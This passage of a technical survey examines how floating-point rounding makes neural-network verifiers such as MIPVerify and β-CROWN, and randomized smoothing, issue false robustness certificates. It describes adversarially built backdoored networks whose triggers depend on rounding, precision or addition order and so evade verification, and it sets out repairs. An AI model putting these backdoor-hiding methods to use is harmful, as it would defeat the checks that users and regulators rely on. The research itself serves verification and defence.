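In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) studied how far a complete verifier's verdict could diverge from the truth on a network designed to exploit rounding. They tested MIPVerify with Gurobi, CPLEX and the open-source solver GLPK.

The team built small networks that trigger the kind of rounding error that can occur in 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, where a small number is lost when added to a much larger one. MIPVerify gave the wrong answer for all 8,500 variants of the simplest design, with all three solvers. The team then attached one of these networks to an MNIST classifier as a backdoor, which changes the predicted digit whenever the image contains a certain faint pattern. For perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, MIPVerify reported that 4.38 percent of the test images were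 misclassified or had a counterexample, the same figure as for the classifier without the backdoor. The correct figure for the classifier with the backdoor was 100 percent.

The network added its terms in an order that preserved the small number, so the deployed network behaved as it would in real-number arithmetic and only the verifier was wrong. The team also built versions without conspicuously large weights, so inspecting the weights is not a reliable protection. When Szász and colleagues retested MIPVerify in 2025, it reported 97 percent robust accuracy for networks with working backdoors.

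Preliminary runs suggested that the problem also affected verifiers other than MIPVerify. Neurify, nnenum and RefinePoly all issued false certificates for the classifier with the backdoor, though RefinePoly did so for only 33 of 980 images. Neurify's bounds included infinite and undefined values, so its result may have had another cause. ReluVal, which rounds its intervals outward, found the counterexamples in the simplest network but could not process the full classifier. Zombori and colleagues doubted that even ReluVal was safe, because it widens every interval by a fixed constant instead of the actual rounding error.

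Two standard attacks did better than the complete verifier. One found counterexamples for more than 30 percent of the images, and the other for more than 90 percent. Neither attack found the backdoor when it used a more complicated trigger pattern.

As a defence, the team proposed randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion before verification. Trained networks tolerate such noise easily, and it changed neither the original classifier's accuracy nor MIPVerify's verdict on it. In a network with the backdoor, the noise stops the large numbers from cancelling exactly. About half the time, this permanently disables the backdoor. Otherwise, the backdoor still works but no longer depends on the rounding error, so the verifier can detect it. In one such case, MIPVerify found counterexamples for 98.3 percent of the test images.

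A single random change therefore exposes the backdoor only about half the time and disables it otherwise. With ten independent changes, the chance that none exposes it is about one in a thousand. Alternatively, the user can verify the changed network and deploy that one, which makes a disabled backdoor harmless. But the defence works only against this attack. The solver still makes rounding errors, and Zombori and colleagues expect that other numerical attacks are possible.

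Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, so these results matter most when the user does not trust its supplier. A regulator certifying a company's product may be in that position.

### Certificates that fail on ordinary models

Rounding also produces false certificates for models not designed to exploit it, though usually only at the very edge of the certified region. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) looked for these failures in linear classifiers and neural networks.

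A two-class linear classifier labels an input x by the sign of w·x + b. Its exact certified radius is |w·x + b|/‖w‖, the distance from x to the boundary between the classes. If rounding makes the computed radius slightly too large, the certified region extends across the boundary. The attack moves an image towards the boundary by the certified distance and then tries many neighbouring floating-point inputs. In one example, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925, and an image at a computed distance of 333.6087764918924 received a different label.

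The computed distance is rounded and may be too small. For the linear classifiers, the team therefore repeated the test with an upper bound on the true distance. For the neural networks, they first found a misclassified image and then asked the verifier to certify exactly that distance. The table shows the attack's success rate in percent. Every entry would be zero if the certificates were sound and the distances exact.

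| Classifier and certificate | Computed distance | Upper bound on true distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | about 50 | about 5 |
| Linear classifiers for MNIST, worst of 45 | 23.24 | 0.16 |
| Network with one hidden neuron, β-CROWN | 2.6 | not tested |
| Network with 100 hidden neurons, Gurobi | 15.83 | not tested |
| Same size, weights restricted to be positive, Gurobi | 60.76 | not tested |

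The rate for random linear classifiers levels off near 50 percent because rounding is about as likely to lower the radius as to raise it. The much smaller numbers in the last column suggest that many of the other successes come from how distance is measured, not from the certificate. Some of the failures on neural networks might also disappear under the stricter test. Gurobi's higher rates may come from its tolerances, which are much larger than the error of a single rounded operation, but the experiment did not separate the effect of tolerances from that of rounding.

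Jin and colleagues show that subtracting a small fixed safety margin from every radius does not work in general, although it would have prevented the example above. The error depends on the size of the numbers and on how many operations the program performs, and they constructed linear classifiers for which it grows to about 1,000 as the number of inputs increases. Instead of a fixed margin, they compute the radius in interval arithmetic with outward rounding and return the lower end of the interval. On the random linear classifiers, this reduced the attack's success to zero in both tests. They did not build this method into a neural network verifier.

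### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns a classifier F into a smoothed classifier, which returns the class that F is most likely to choose after a program has added independent normal noise, with standard deviation σ, to every input coordinate. Suppose F chooses that class with probability at least p, where p is above ½. Then no change to the input with a Euclidean length below

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

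can alter the result. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius R is about 1.16.

The formula comes from the worst case, a classifier F whose two classes meet at a flat boundary. Moving the input straight towards the boundary by a distance t reduces the probability of the winning class from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ), which reaches ½ when t = R. For any other F with the same p, the probability falls no faster.

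The true probability is usually impossible to compute, so the program estimates it by sampling. A typical run classifies 100,000 noisy copies of the image and calculates a lower confidence bound that exceeds the true probability in at most 0.1 percent of runs. When the bound is too high, the certificate may be false, so up to one in 1,000 certified images may have a false certificate on average. A bound that is too low shortens the certified radius, which can cause only false alarms. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same class, the bound on p is only about 0.99993, so R cannot exceed 3.81σ.

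Jin and colleagues also attacked smoothed classifiers for MNIST, and reported success rates of up to 21.11 percent where the stated failure probability was 0.1 percent. These rates are weak evidence of rounding errors. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce the result, and raised two objections in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022). The attack counted an image as misclassified after a simple majority vote, without checking that the majority was large enough to rule out chance. It also tried many candidates per image, which made a chance success more likely. The reported rates are consistent with this explanation, as they fell from 21.11 percent with 100 samples per vote to 4.79 percent with 10,000.

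Voráček and Hein wrote a one-line classifier of a single number that shows a clearer failure. Smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 around the input 210/255, but the input 0, which is only 0.82 away, belongs to the other class. The radius is large because nearly all the votes at 210/255 went to one class, yet that class received only 46 percent of the votes at 0.

The classifier exploits the smoothing proof's assumption that noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlap, so that votes about one input also carry information about the other. In floating-point arithmetic, adding noise to a number and rounding the sum can produce only some results, and which ones depends on the original number. The last digits therefore often reveal which input the noise was added to. One pixel reveals little, though at least one noisy value in a hundred identifies the input, but an image has thousands of pixels.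 If the chance that a noisy value could have come from either image is 0.99 per pixel, the chance for all 1,536 pixels together is about 2 in 10 million. A sample of 100,000 noisy copies will then probably contain none that could have come from either image.

Voráček and Hein used this effect to build a classifier for CIFAR-10, with the ten classes merged into two, that obtained certificates of radius 3 for all of the first 1,000 test images, even though each image had a counterexample at a distance of at most 1. Like the networks that MIPVerify wrongly certified, this classifier had to be deliberately designed. For ordinary trained classifiers, they found no substantial difference between the unsound certificates and sound ones.

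The repair uses the fact that pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255. The smoothed classifier rounds each noisy pixel to a whole number before it passes the image to F. The noisy pixel then has only finitely many possible values, so a program can calculate their probabilities in advance, to any accuracy, with exact arithmetic. The program draws the values by comparing random 64-bit integers with precomputed thresholds, so it never adds floating-point noise to a pixel. For the one-line classifier, the certified radius falls to 0.6, which is less than the distance to the counterexample.

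The repair adds almost no computing time if the program uses the same random noise for every image. Each certificate keeps its stated failure probability, but the failures are no longer independent. The table gives the time per image in seconds, with 100,000 samples for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

| Images | Standard method | Sound, shared noise | Sound, new noise for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
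| CIFAR-10 | 9.82 | 9.87 | 31.70 |
| ImageNet | 8.65 | 8.67 | 129 |

The sound method barely changes certified accuracy. On 500 CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.25, it certified 60.0 percent at radius 0.5, compared with 60.2 percent for the standard method. If the inputs are real numbers instead of pixel values, the user can first round the input to a grid, then reduce the certified radius by the distance the input moved.

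Unlike MILP verifiers, smoothing also accounts for rounding inside the network. Its certificate holds for any classifier F, even a random one, as long as F's answers do not depend on earlier ones. F can therefore be the network as it runs, and the certificate covers the smoothed version of that network.

### Safe rounding and exact arithmetic

Outward rounding keeps bounds sound despite rounding errors in any verifier that computes them through a sequence of basic operations. It widens the intervals slightly, which can cause more false alarms, but the slowdown is often the bigger drawback. On a CPU, the verifier PyRAT rounds outward and has to keep switching the hardware between rounding up and rounding down. Its GPU version relies on PyTorch, a software library that offers no control over rounding direction, so it can't guarantee sound bounds.

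Exact rational arithmetic avoids rounding by storing every number as a fraction. Floating-point weights are fractions, so the program can represent them exactly. But multiplying fractions produces longer numerators and denominators. When Gram iteration bounds a spectral norm, for example, each step can double the number of digits. Murray found exact arithmetic too slow for large networks, so he ran the iteration in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic and added a bound on the accumulated rounding error. The result is provably never below the true norm, and the program is orders of magnitude faster.

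MILP solvers can combine the two approaches. One way to obtain a safe bound starts from constraints of the form Ax ≥ b and an objective c·x to be minimised. For any list of non-negative multipliers λ, every solution x satisfies

c·x ≥ λ·b + (c − Aᵀλ)·x.

If each variable has a lower and an upper limit, the smallest possible value of the right-hand side is easy to calculate. The solver can take the multipliers λ from a fast floating-point calculation and then evaluate this bound with downward rounding. Poor multipliers make the bound weaker but never false, just as a poor α does in α-CROWN. In the earlier example, 1 − 10⁻⁷·x with x up to 10⁸, the only constraints are the limits on x, and the method gives the correct bound of −9.

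*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) describes the first version of the solver SCIP that lets users solve MILPs exactly, without tolerances. SCIP uses floating-point arithmetic with safe rounding wherever it can, because exact arithmetic is slower. It can also record its reasoning in a file that a separate program can check. The exact mode handles only linear constraints, so it suits ReLU networks but not networks with tanh.

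A verifier must also compute the bounds l and u safely. If a rounding error makes u too small, the constraint y ≤ u·d may exclude a real counterexample. Even an exact solver can then find the constraints infeasible although the counterexample exists.

Exact solving is slower for several reasons. *Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis* (2024) explains that a floating-point solver may discard a branch because it seems infeasible within the tolerance, while an exact solver still has to solve that branch's linear program. In numerically difficult cases, discarding the branch may be a mistake. Long denominators can also slow down the exact linear programs. *A Computational Status Update for Exact Rational Mixed Integer Programming* (2021) reports that exact solvers lacked many of the techniques that make floating-point solvers fast. Some of these techniques have since become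 available. *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (2023) found that safely rounded cutting planes help an exact solver nearly as much as ordinary ones help a floating-point solver.

### Constraint programming on graphics processors

*Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, 2026) replaces MILP solvers with JET, which uses interval constraint propagation with outward rounding, much like dReal, and runs on graphics processors. JET represents each ReLU directly as a maximum, so it needs no variables like d. It passes bounds forwards from the input and backwards from the condition for a counterexample, and it splits only the input variables, because they determine all the other variables.

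For each box, JET evaluates the network at the midpoint and returns "sat" if that point is a counterexample. If some boxes shrink to a width of 10⁻⁶ without a decision, JET returns "unknown", whereas a delta-decision procedure would return "delta-sat".

Tsao and Talbot solved a system of six trigonometric equations with both Gurobi and the interval solver IBEX to show why MILP solvers are unsafe. For three of the six angles, Gurobi's value lay outside the closest interval that IBEX had proved to contain a solution. The discrepancies were around 10⁻¹⁴, far below Gurobi's tolerances. The example therefore shows that Gurobi's solutions are approximate, but not that it would return a wrong verdict about a network.

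Tsao and Talbot's comparison of verifiers provides stronger evidence. They chose nine problems from the SAT-ReLU benchmark, allowed five minutes for each and switched off the attacks that many tools run first. On a CPU, α,β-CROWN certified two properties that have counterexamples. On a GPU, it certified one of them, and PyRAT certified both. Tsao and Talbot attribute such errors to rounding, although the comparison alone can't rule out ordinary software bugs. With outward rounding on a CPU, PyRAT made no mistakes but finished only one problem.

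JET made no mistakes either, but it found only two counterexamples and ran out of time on the other seven problems, so it proved no properties. Marabou, another complete verifier, found six counterexamples in the same test, and NeuralSAT solved eight of the nine problems with the help of an MILP solver. Tsao and Talbot suspect that JET's intervals are too loose and that it slows down because it breaks every weighted sum into many three-variable constraints. They plan to use bounds that track the dependencies between neurons.

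## Numerical errors in the network as it runs

A verifier that made no numerical errors could still certify a network that misclassifies inputs in the certified region. Its proof would be about the real-number network, but the deployed network rounds after almost every operation. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its certificates are always true of the real-number network, and practically sound if they are always true of the deployed one.

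To state the practical claim, let E stand for everything about the deployment that affects the arithmetic, including the number format, the order of operations, the software and the hardware. If the order can change from run to run, a single input x has a set of possible outputs, r(x, E). The claim is then:

for every x in D that the number format can represent, and every z in r(x, E), z ≥ 0.

The theoretical claim was "for every x in D, f(x) ≥ 0". The practical claim covers only the inputs that a computer can represent, but it may cover several outputs for each one. Neither claim implies the other. If the only counterexamples in real arithmetic are inputs that the computer cannot represent, the theoretical claim is false but the practical one may be true. The dangerous case, in which the theoretical claim is true and the practical one is false, can arise in a sum of three numbers.

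### When intervals contain the deployed result

Suppose a neuron adds 1, 1 and 2^24 in 32-bit arithmetic. The exact sum is 16,777,218, which the format can represent. A verifier that adds the two ones first never has to round, so even with outward rounding its interval contains only the exact sum. A machine that starts with 2^24 rounds 2^24 + 1 down to 2^24, then adds the other 1 and rounds down to 2^24 again, so its result is outside the verifier's interval.

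| Order of addition | Result with ordinary rounding | Interval with outward rounding |
|---|---|---|
| (1 + 1) + 2^24 | 2^24 + 2 | from 2^24 + 2 to 2^24 + 2 |
| (2^24 + 1) + 1 | 2^24 | from 2^24 to 2^24 + 4 |

If the verifier adds in the order shown in the top row and the machine uses the order in the row below, the verifier can prove that the sum is at least 2^24 + 2, but the machine returns 2^24. The verifier's arithmetic was already exact, so switching to exact arithmetic would not help. If the verifier had used the machine's order, its interval would have contained both results.

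Szász and colleagues proved that the interval computed with outward rounding always contains both the exact sum and the rounded result of adding the terms in the same order at the same precision. The proof takes the additions one at a time. If the intervals for two terms contain the machine's values for them, then adding the lower ends and rounding down gives at most the machine's result, and adding the upper ends and rounding up gives at least that result. A verifier that follows the machine's order is therefore practically sound.

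This guarantee no longer holds if the machine may add the terms in any order. For every standard rounding mode, Szász and colleagues give a sum and an order for which the verifier's interval does not contain a result that the machine can produce. The sum in the table is their example for the usual mode.

A verifier could cover every order of addition by computing the lower bound with the order that gives the smallest result and the upper bound with the order that gives the largest. No simple rule finds these orders. Adding the largest number first gave the smallest result in the table, but with 2^24 and three copies of 1.25 it gives 2^24 + 6, whereas adding the small numbers first gives 2^24 + 4. The similar problem of finding the order with the smallest worst-case error is NP-hard, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the extreme orders is too.

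Tighter bounding methods have the same weakness. CROWN and DeepPoly improve on intervals by tracking how neurons depend on each other, but the terms here are constants with no dependencies, so both methods reduce to interval arithmetic. The zonotope verifiers DeepZ and RefineZono add a margin for rounding at each addition. That margin covers the three-term sum but not a longer one. If the sum is 2^24 plus nine ones, a machine that starts with 2^24 rounds away each one and returns 2^24, while a zonotope verifier that adds the ones first computes a lower bound above that result.

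### Why the order varies

Software libraries, rather than the user, usually determine the order of a neural network's additions, based on the processor, the sizes of the matrices and the amount of work waiting. In *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023) ran the same networks on the same inputs on 75 platforms and found that the results differed between platforms and sometimes between runs on the same platform. On CPUs, the main cause was how the software used instructions that process several numbers at once. On GPUs, it was the choice of convolution algorithm, which the software makes at run time.

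The effect occurs even in a very regular calculation. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) summed the squared entries of a 100 by 100 matrix whose entries are all 0.01. The exact sum is 1, but an Nvidia A100 returned about 0.99999994 and an H100 about 0.99999905, because the software grouped the terms differently on the two GPUs.

Results can also change on a single machine. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that they change with the batch size, the number of inputs processed together, because the software uses different methods for small and large batches. On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many requests others are sending, so two users who submit the same input can get different outputs. The paper also shows that the unpredictable timing of parallel processors, a common explanation, is usually not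 the cause for language models. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gave identical bits every time.

Some operations give different results when repeated under identical conditions. *Mind the Gap* (2025), which compared the outputs of 87,840 models across hardware platforms, describes an operation that always gave the same result on Nvidia hardware but produced three different results in 10,000 identical runs on AMD hardware.

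These differences seldom change a classifier's label. In an example from Schlögl and colleagues, two Intel processors labelled an image "shirt" with confidence 0.98742348, and an AMD processor gave the same label with confidence 0.98742346. For a borderline image, the Intel processors returned "shirt" with confidence 0.50000011, while the AMD processor returned 0.49999996 and changed the label to "coat". But a sound verifier would not certify the borderline image at any useful radius, because a slight change to the image would also change its label. Differences between machines can therefore make a certificate false only if its margin is smaller than the rounding error.

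### Certificates with almost no margin

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for such certificates on networks that nobody had tampered with. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and verified them with MIPVerify, the complete verifier from the previous section. Each pixel could change by up to 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

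Most certified images have a comfortable margin, so the team darkened each image until MIPVerify only just certified it. They sought a brightness at which the verifier certified the image but no longer did so when they reduced the brightness by another ten-millionth of the original. Images with an arbitrarily small margin must exist for any continuous network that classifies some input robustly and does not give every input the same class. This is because the smallest margin in the region around an image changes continuously as the image changes, and is positive for some images and negative for others, so it takes every value in between.

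The team then searched the certified region for an input that the deployed network misclassified. They started from the input with the smallest margin and made random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel. Changes this small affect the computed outputs irregularly, even when no ReLU switches between active and inactive and the real-number network is therefore linear.

They repeated the search with five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch. The table gives the number of false certificates they found among 32 images from each dataset.

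| Convolution method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

Of the 320 cases, 82 produced a counterexample. The rate would probably be lower for ordinary images, because the team chose the brightness to make the margins as small as possible. Some of the certificates may also be false of the real-number network, because Gurobi, the solver that MIPVerify used, has default tolerances larger than these margins. But MIPVerify issued only one certificate per image, so its errors cannot explain the differences between the rows. The Winograd method, which is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors, produced the most false certificates on both datasets.

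It was much harder to get a false certificate from CROWN, an incomplete verifier. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds are too loose to prove a property that holds by a tiny margin. The looseness that causes its false alarms therefore also prevented false certificates. To get one, Jia and Rinard had to design a network themselves, and they then found counterexamples with all five convolution methods. Their design exploits the fact that verifiers commonly merge a layer with the next one when every ReLU in it is always active, which replaces the sums that the network computes with different ones.

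Like Jin and colleagues, Jia and Rinard reject a fixed safety margin, such as verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, because someone who supplies the weights can make the rounding error much larger.

### Counterexamples to an exact certifier

Murray tested a Lipschitz certifier that computes in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof that it is sound for the network computed in real arithmetic. This rules out errors inside the certifier, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the deployed network.

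Like other Lipschitz certifiers, it accepts an input x if the margin m(x) is greater than L·ε. L is usually larger than necessary, and this slack could plausibly have compensated for the rounding errors too, as CROWN's loose bounds did for the darkened images.

Whether it does depends on three quantities. Write e(x) for the error that rounding adds to the margin, so that the network computes m(x) + e(x). Let s be the amount by which this computed margin exceeds L·ε. For another input x′ within ε of x, let c be the amount by which L·ε overestimates the true drop in the margin, m(x) − m(x′). The computed margin at x′ is then

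s + c − (e(x) − e(x′)).

The certificate can fail at x′ only if the two rounding errors differ by at least s + c. At smaller radii c gives less protection, because it is of the same order as L·ε, while the rounding errors do not shrink with the radius. Suppose L is 10, but the margin actually changes by at most 5 per unit of distance. At a radius of 0.3, c is at least 1.5. At a radius of 10⁻⁷, it can be as small as 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is about the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers from 4 to 8.

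Murray searched for counterexamples on three networks, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST. His program started from a test image, crossed the decision boundary, and then narrowed the gap between two inputs on opposite sides until one was certified at a radius that included the other. He stopped after finding 30 such pairs for each network and number format, and rechecked every pair in exact arithmetic.

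| Number format | Radii of the false certificates |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | about 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| 32-bit | about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 64-bit | about 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Being conservative therefore does not make the certifier sound in practice. The failures also do not depend on an unpredictable order of operations, because the network ran in strictly standard arithmetic, with each result rounded to the nearest representable number.

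The radii are far too small to matter to most users. The networks' standard radii are 0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10, measured as Euclidean distances with pixel values from 0 to 1. Changing a single pixel by one step out of 255 already moves an image by about 0.004. Murray therefore also attacked ordinary test images at the standard radii, and allowed only counterexamples that were valid 8-bit images. He found none on the three normally trained networks. The search could have missed some, but the result fits the formula, because most certified images have a large s and 32-bit rounding errors are tiny.

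He then let an adversary choose the weights. The altered networks contain large numbers that cancel exactly in real arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, the large numbers also cancel, but the rounding errors they caused remain. In the MNIST network, this increased the gap between the deployed and real-number outputs by about six orders of magnitude, but test accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent. The other two networks each lost less than two percentage points of accuracy.

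| Network | False certificates, normal training | False certificates, adversary's weights | Share of the altered network's certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 found | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0 found | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 found | 370 | 7.9% |

These are ordinary test images at the standard radii, and the counts are lower bounds. For MNIST, the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images.

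The certifier cannot distinguish the altered networks from the normal ones, because its check uses only the margin and L. The alteration barely changes the margins and does not change L. The networks differ in their rounding errors, which the check does not include. A larger L would not solve the problem, because a Lipschitz bound allows only a small change in the output when two inputs are very close, while rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close they are. The certifier needs a separate bound on the rounding error, which Murray then derives.

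### Networks that detect where they are running

An adversary can do much more damage than a few hundred false certificates. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour on nearly every image depends on how they are deployed. They started with an accurate MNIST classifier and added backdoors similar to the one Zombori and colleagues used, but triggered by the arithmetic instead of the image. The backdoors compute small sums whose results depend on the precision or the order of addition.

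Two of the networks respond to precision. Their test accuracy was as follows:

| Network | Run in 32-bit | Run in 64-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor active in 32-bit | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Backdoor active in 64-bit | 98.11% | 0.11% |

The weights and images are the same across each row. If an engineer tested the first network in 64-bit arithmetic and then deployed it in 32-bit to save memory, the deployed network would misclassify almost every image.

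The behavior of three more networks, Order1, Order2 and Order3, depends on the order in which numbers are added. The team ran them with two software libraries, PyTorch and Flux, on a CPU and a GPU, with batches of one and ten images. In PyTorch on the GPU, Order1's accuracy rose from 0.11 to 98.11 percent when the batch size went from one to ten. Order2 failed only in Flux on the GPU with a batch size of one. Order3 worked correctly in all eight settings, because very few orders activate its backdoor.

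The team then tested whether eight verifiers, in ten configurations, would certify the networks on 100 test images. A verifier passed only if it certified none of the images.

| Verifier | Precision | Order1 | Order2 | Order3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, GCP-CROWN | missed | caught | missed | missed |
| β-CROWN (three configurations) | missed | caught | missed | missed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | missed | caught | caught | missed |

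Every verifier missed the precision backdoor and Order3. All caught Order1, as the theory predicts, because intervals computed in the usual order contain the result that activates it. Szász and colleagues attribute the successes on Order2 to luck, such as wider intervals happening to include the dangerous result.

How serious these failures are depends on what the verifier is meant to guarantee. The backdoors in Order2 and Order3 are inactive in exact arithmetic, so the certificates for those networks were true of the real-number network, which is all that most verifiers are meant to cover. It would be a mistake to apply those certificates to the deployed network. One failure on the precision test was worse. β-CROWN, running in 32-bit arithmetic, certified the network whose backdoor is active in 64-bit arithmetic. That backdoor responds to a small term that is lost in 32-bit arithmetic but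 kept in both 64-bit and exact arithmetic, so the certificate was false even of the real-number network.

Szász and colleagues never saw Order3 misbehave in any setting they tried, so one might argue that a verifier does no harm by approving it. They reply that a verifier should account for every order a complicated system might use, because nobody can list them all. This standard is right if the weights come from an untrusted source, since an attacker who knows the target system can aim for an order that it does use. It may be too strict for a device that always runs the same code on the same chip.

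### Accidents and attacks

In all these experiments, false certificates at ordinary radii and on ordinary images appeared only when someone had chosen the weights to cause them. For a network trained normally and run in 32-bit arithmetic, Murray's results suggest that rounding in the deployed network is a small risk. But the evidence comes from three fairly small networks and a search that can miss counterexamples, and a certificate is supposed to make such evidence unnecessary. *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (2025) gives some reason for caution, since it reports that standard robustness results may be up to 4.6 percent too high when they ignore the order in which a GPU adds numbers. That figure is for robustness against attacks, mainly in networks that process graphs, not for certificates.

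Lower precision makes accidental errors more likely. Many large models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only 7 bits for the significand. Numbers from 4 to 8 are then 1/32 apart, so a margin of 0.3 between two scores in this range is only about ten steps, compared with more than 600,000 in 32-bit arithmetic. Murray's false certificates in float16, the other common 16-bit format, which keeps 10 bits, had radii thousands of times larger than those in 32-bit. Even the largest, however, was about fifteen times smaller than the smallest standard radius.

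Low precision can greatly change a language model's output, because the model chooses one word fragment, or token, at a time, and each choice becomes part of the input for the next. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding error can change which one is chosen and therefore everything that follows. Thinking Machines Lab asked a model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with all deliberate randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

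*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on test scores. It ran four models with 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, also without deliberate randomness. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the combinations in bfloat16 and 5.74 in the other 16-bit format. Its accuracy did not vary in 32-bit arithmetic.

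*Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a medical language model's outputs on one GPU and on two. With ordinary, unaltered questions, the outputs differed for 25.5 percent of one collection and 45.8 percent of another. These figures count every difference in output, whether or not either answer was wrong.

These language-model experiments show that results from evaluating a model on one system may not hold for the same model on another, and a formal proof about the real-number network does not remove that problem. None of the experiments involved a certificate, so they are not evidence of false certificates.

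An attacker who controls only the inputs can also exploit the differences. Wang and colleagues searched for slightly altered medical images that a model classified correctly on one GPU and incorrectly on several. They succeeded on 21 to 27 percent of the images for the image classifier ResNet-18, and on more than 90 percent for some models that combine images and text. A researcher at the Berlin institute BIFOLD describes a similar attack, in which a model might label the same image "cat" when run with one mathematics library and "dog" with another. These inputs lie very close to a decision boundary. A sound verifier would not certify a region around them, but it might certify a region that is centered on a nearby image and only just reaches them, as in Jia and Rinard's experiment.

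An attacker who controls the weights has much more power. Möller and colleagues made a chosen image receive different labels on two types of GPU in over 90 percent of attempts, with almost no loss of accuracy on other images. Their method also moves the decision boundary close to the chosen image, so a verifier that tested that image would probably refuse to certify it. The backdoors of Szász and colleagues are more dangerous to someone who relies on certificates, because the real-number network behaves well everywhere and a theoretically sound verifier has nothing to find. When the weights come from an outside supplier, a certificate for the real-number network is therefore very weak evidence about the deployed one.

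### Making the order predictable

Since interval arithmetic is practically sound when the order of addition is known, one remedy is to make the deployed network always add in the same order. Developers of language models have been working on this for other reasons, such as making tests repeatable and training more stable. Their main tool is batch-invariant software, which processes each input in the same way regardless of how many others are in its batch. When Thinking Machines Lab used it, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

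The early deterministic versions were slow. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, the time to answer 1,000 requests rose from 26 to 42 seconds. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that the deterministic modes of two widely used serving programs, SGLang and vLLM, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. With SGLang's standard settings, however, changing only the load on the server changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

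The slowdown from batch invariance has since shrunk. Xin and colleagues observed that many fast routines are already batch-invariant, and results vary because the software switches between routines as the batch changes. Their system fixes only the values that control this choice, and takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as with the standard settings. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant and deterministic software for training and running a large model, with minimal loss of speed.

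A verifier has to know the order of operations and follow it, so a repeatable result is not enough. Part of that order is set by the GPU's instructions for multiplying small blocks of numbers, and different instructions may add the terms differently. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) compared the internal values of a language model on seven types of GPU. The values matched exactly across ten runs on the same type and across types from the same hardware generation, such as the H100 and H200, but they differed between generations. A certificate that depends on one order of operations may therefore stop being valid when the operator switches to newer GPUs, even if the weights and software stay the same.

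## Verifiers that account for the network's rounding

A verifier can prove a property of the deployed network by proving a slightly stronger property of the real-number network. Suppose rounding changes the margin between two class scores by at most E at every input in the region D. If the real-number margin is above E on all of D, the deployed margin is above zero there, and the classification cannot change.

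Finding E is the difficult part. The verifier has to calculate E from the weights and the number format, because D contains too many inputs for it to measure E and an adversary can choose weights that push the errors past any fixed value. In 2020, Jia and Rinard wrote that users who wanted sound results had few choices, especially if they relied on accelerated software. Users have more choices now, but each covers only some networks and some hardware.

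### A Lipschitz constant plus a rounding bound

Murray applied this recipe to Lipschitz certification. The deployed network itself has no useful Lipschitz constant, because rounding can make its output jump between inputs that are very close together. For example, when x is between 0 and 100, (x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴ equals x in exact arithmetic, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the result is 0 for x = 1 but 2 for the next number above 1, which is about 10⁻⁷ away. A constant that allowed for this jump would have to be about 17 million, even though the computed result is never more than 1 away from x. Murray therefore kept the constant of the real-number network and bounded the deviation caused by rounding separately.

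The bound starts from a single operation. With rounding to the nearest number, a 32-bit operation has a relative error of at most u = 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. In a weighted sum of n terms, each term goes through at most n roundings. The error of the sum is therefore at most

((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × (the sum of the absolute values of the terms),

plus a minute allowance for results very close to zero. The first factor is roughly n·u as long as n·u is small.

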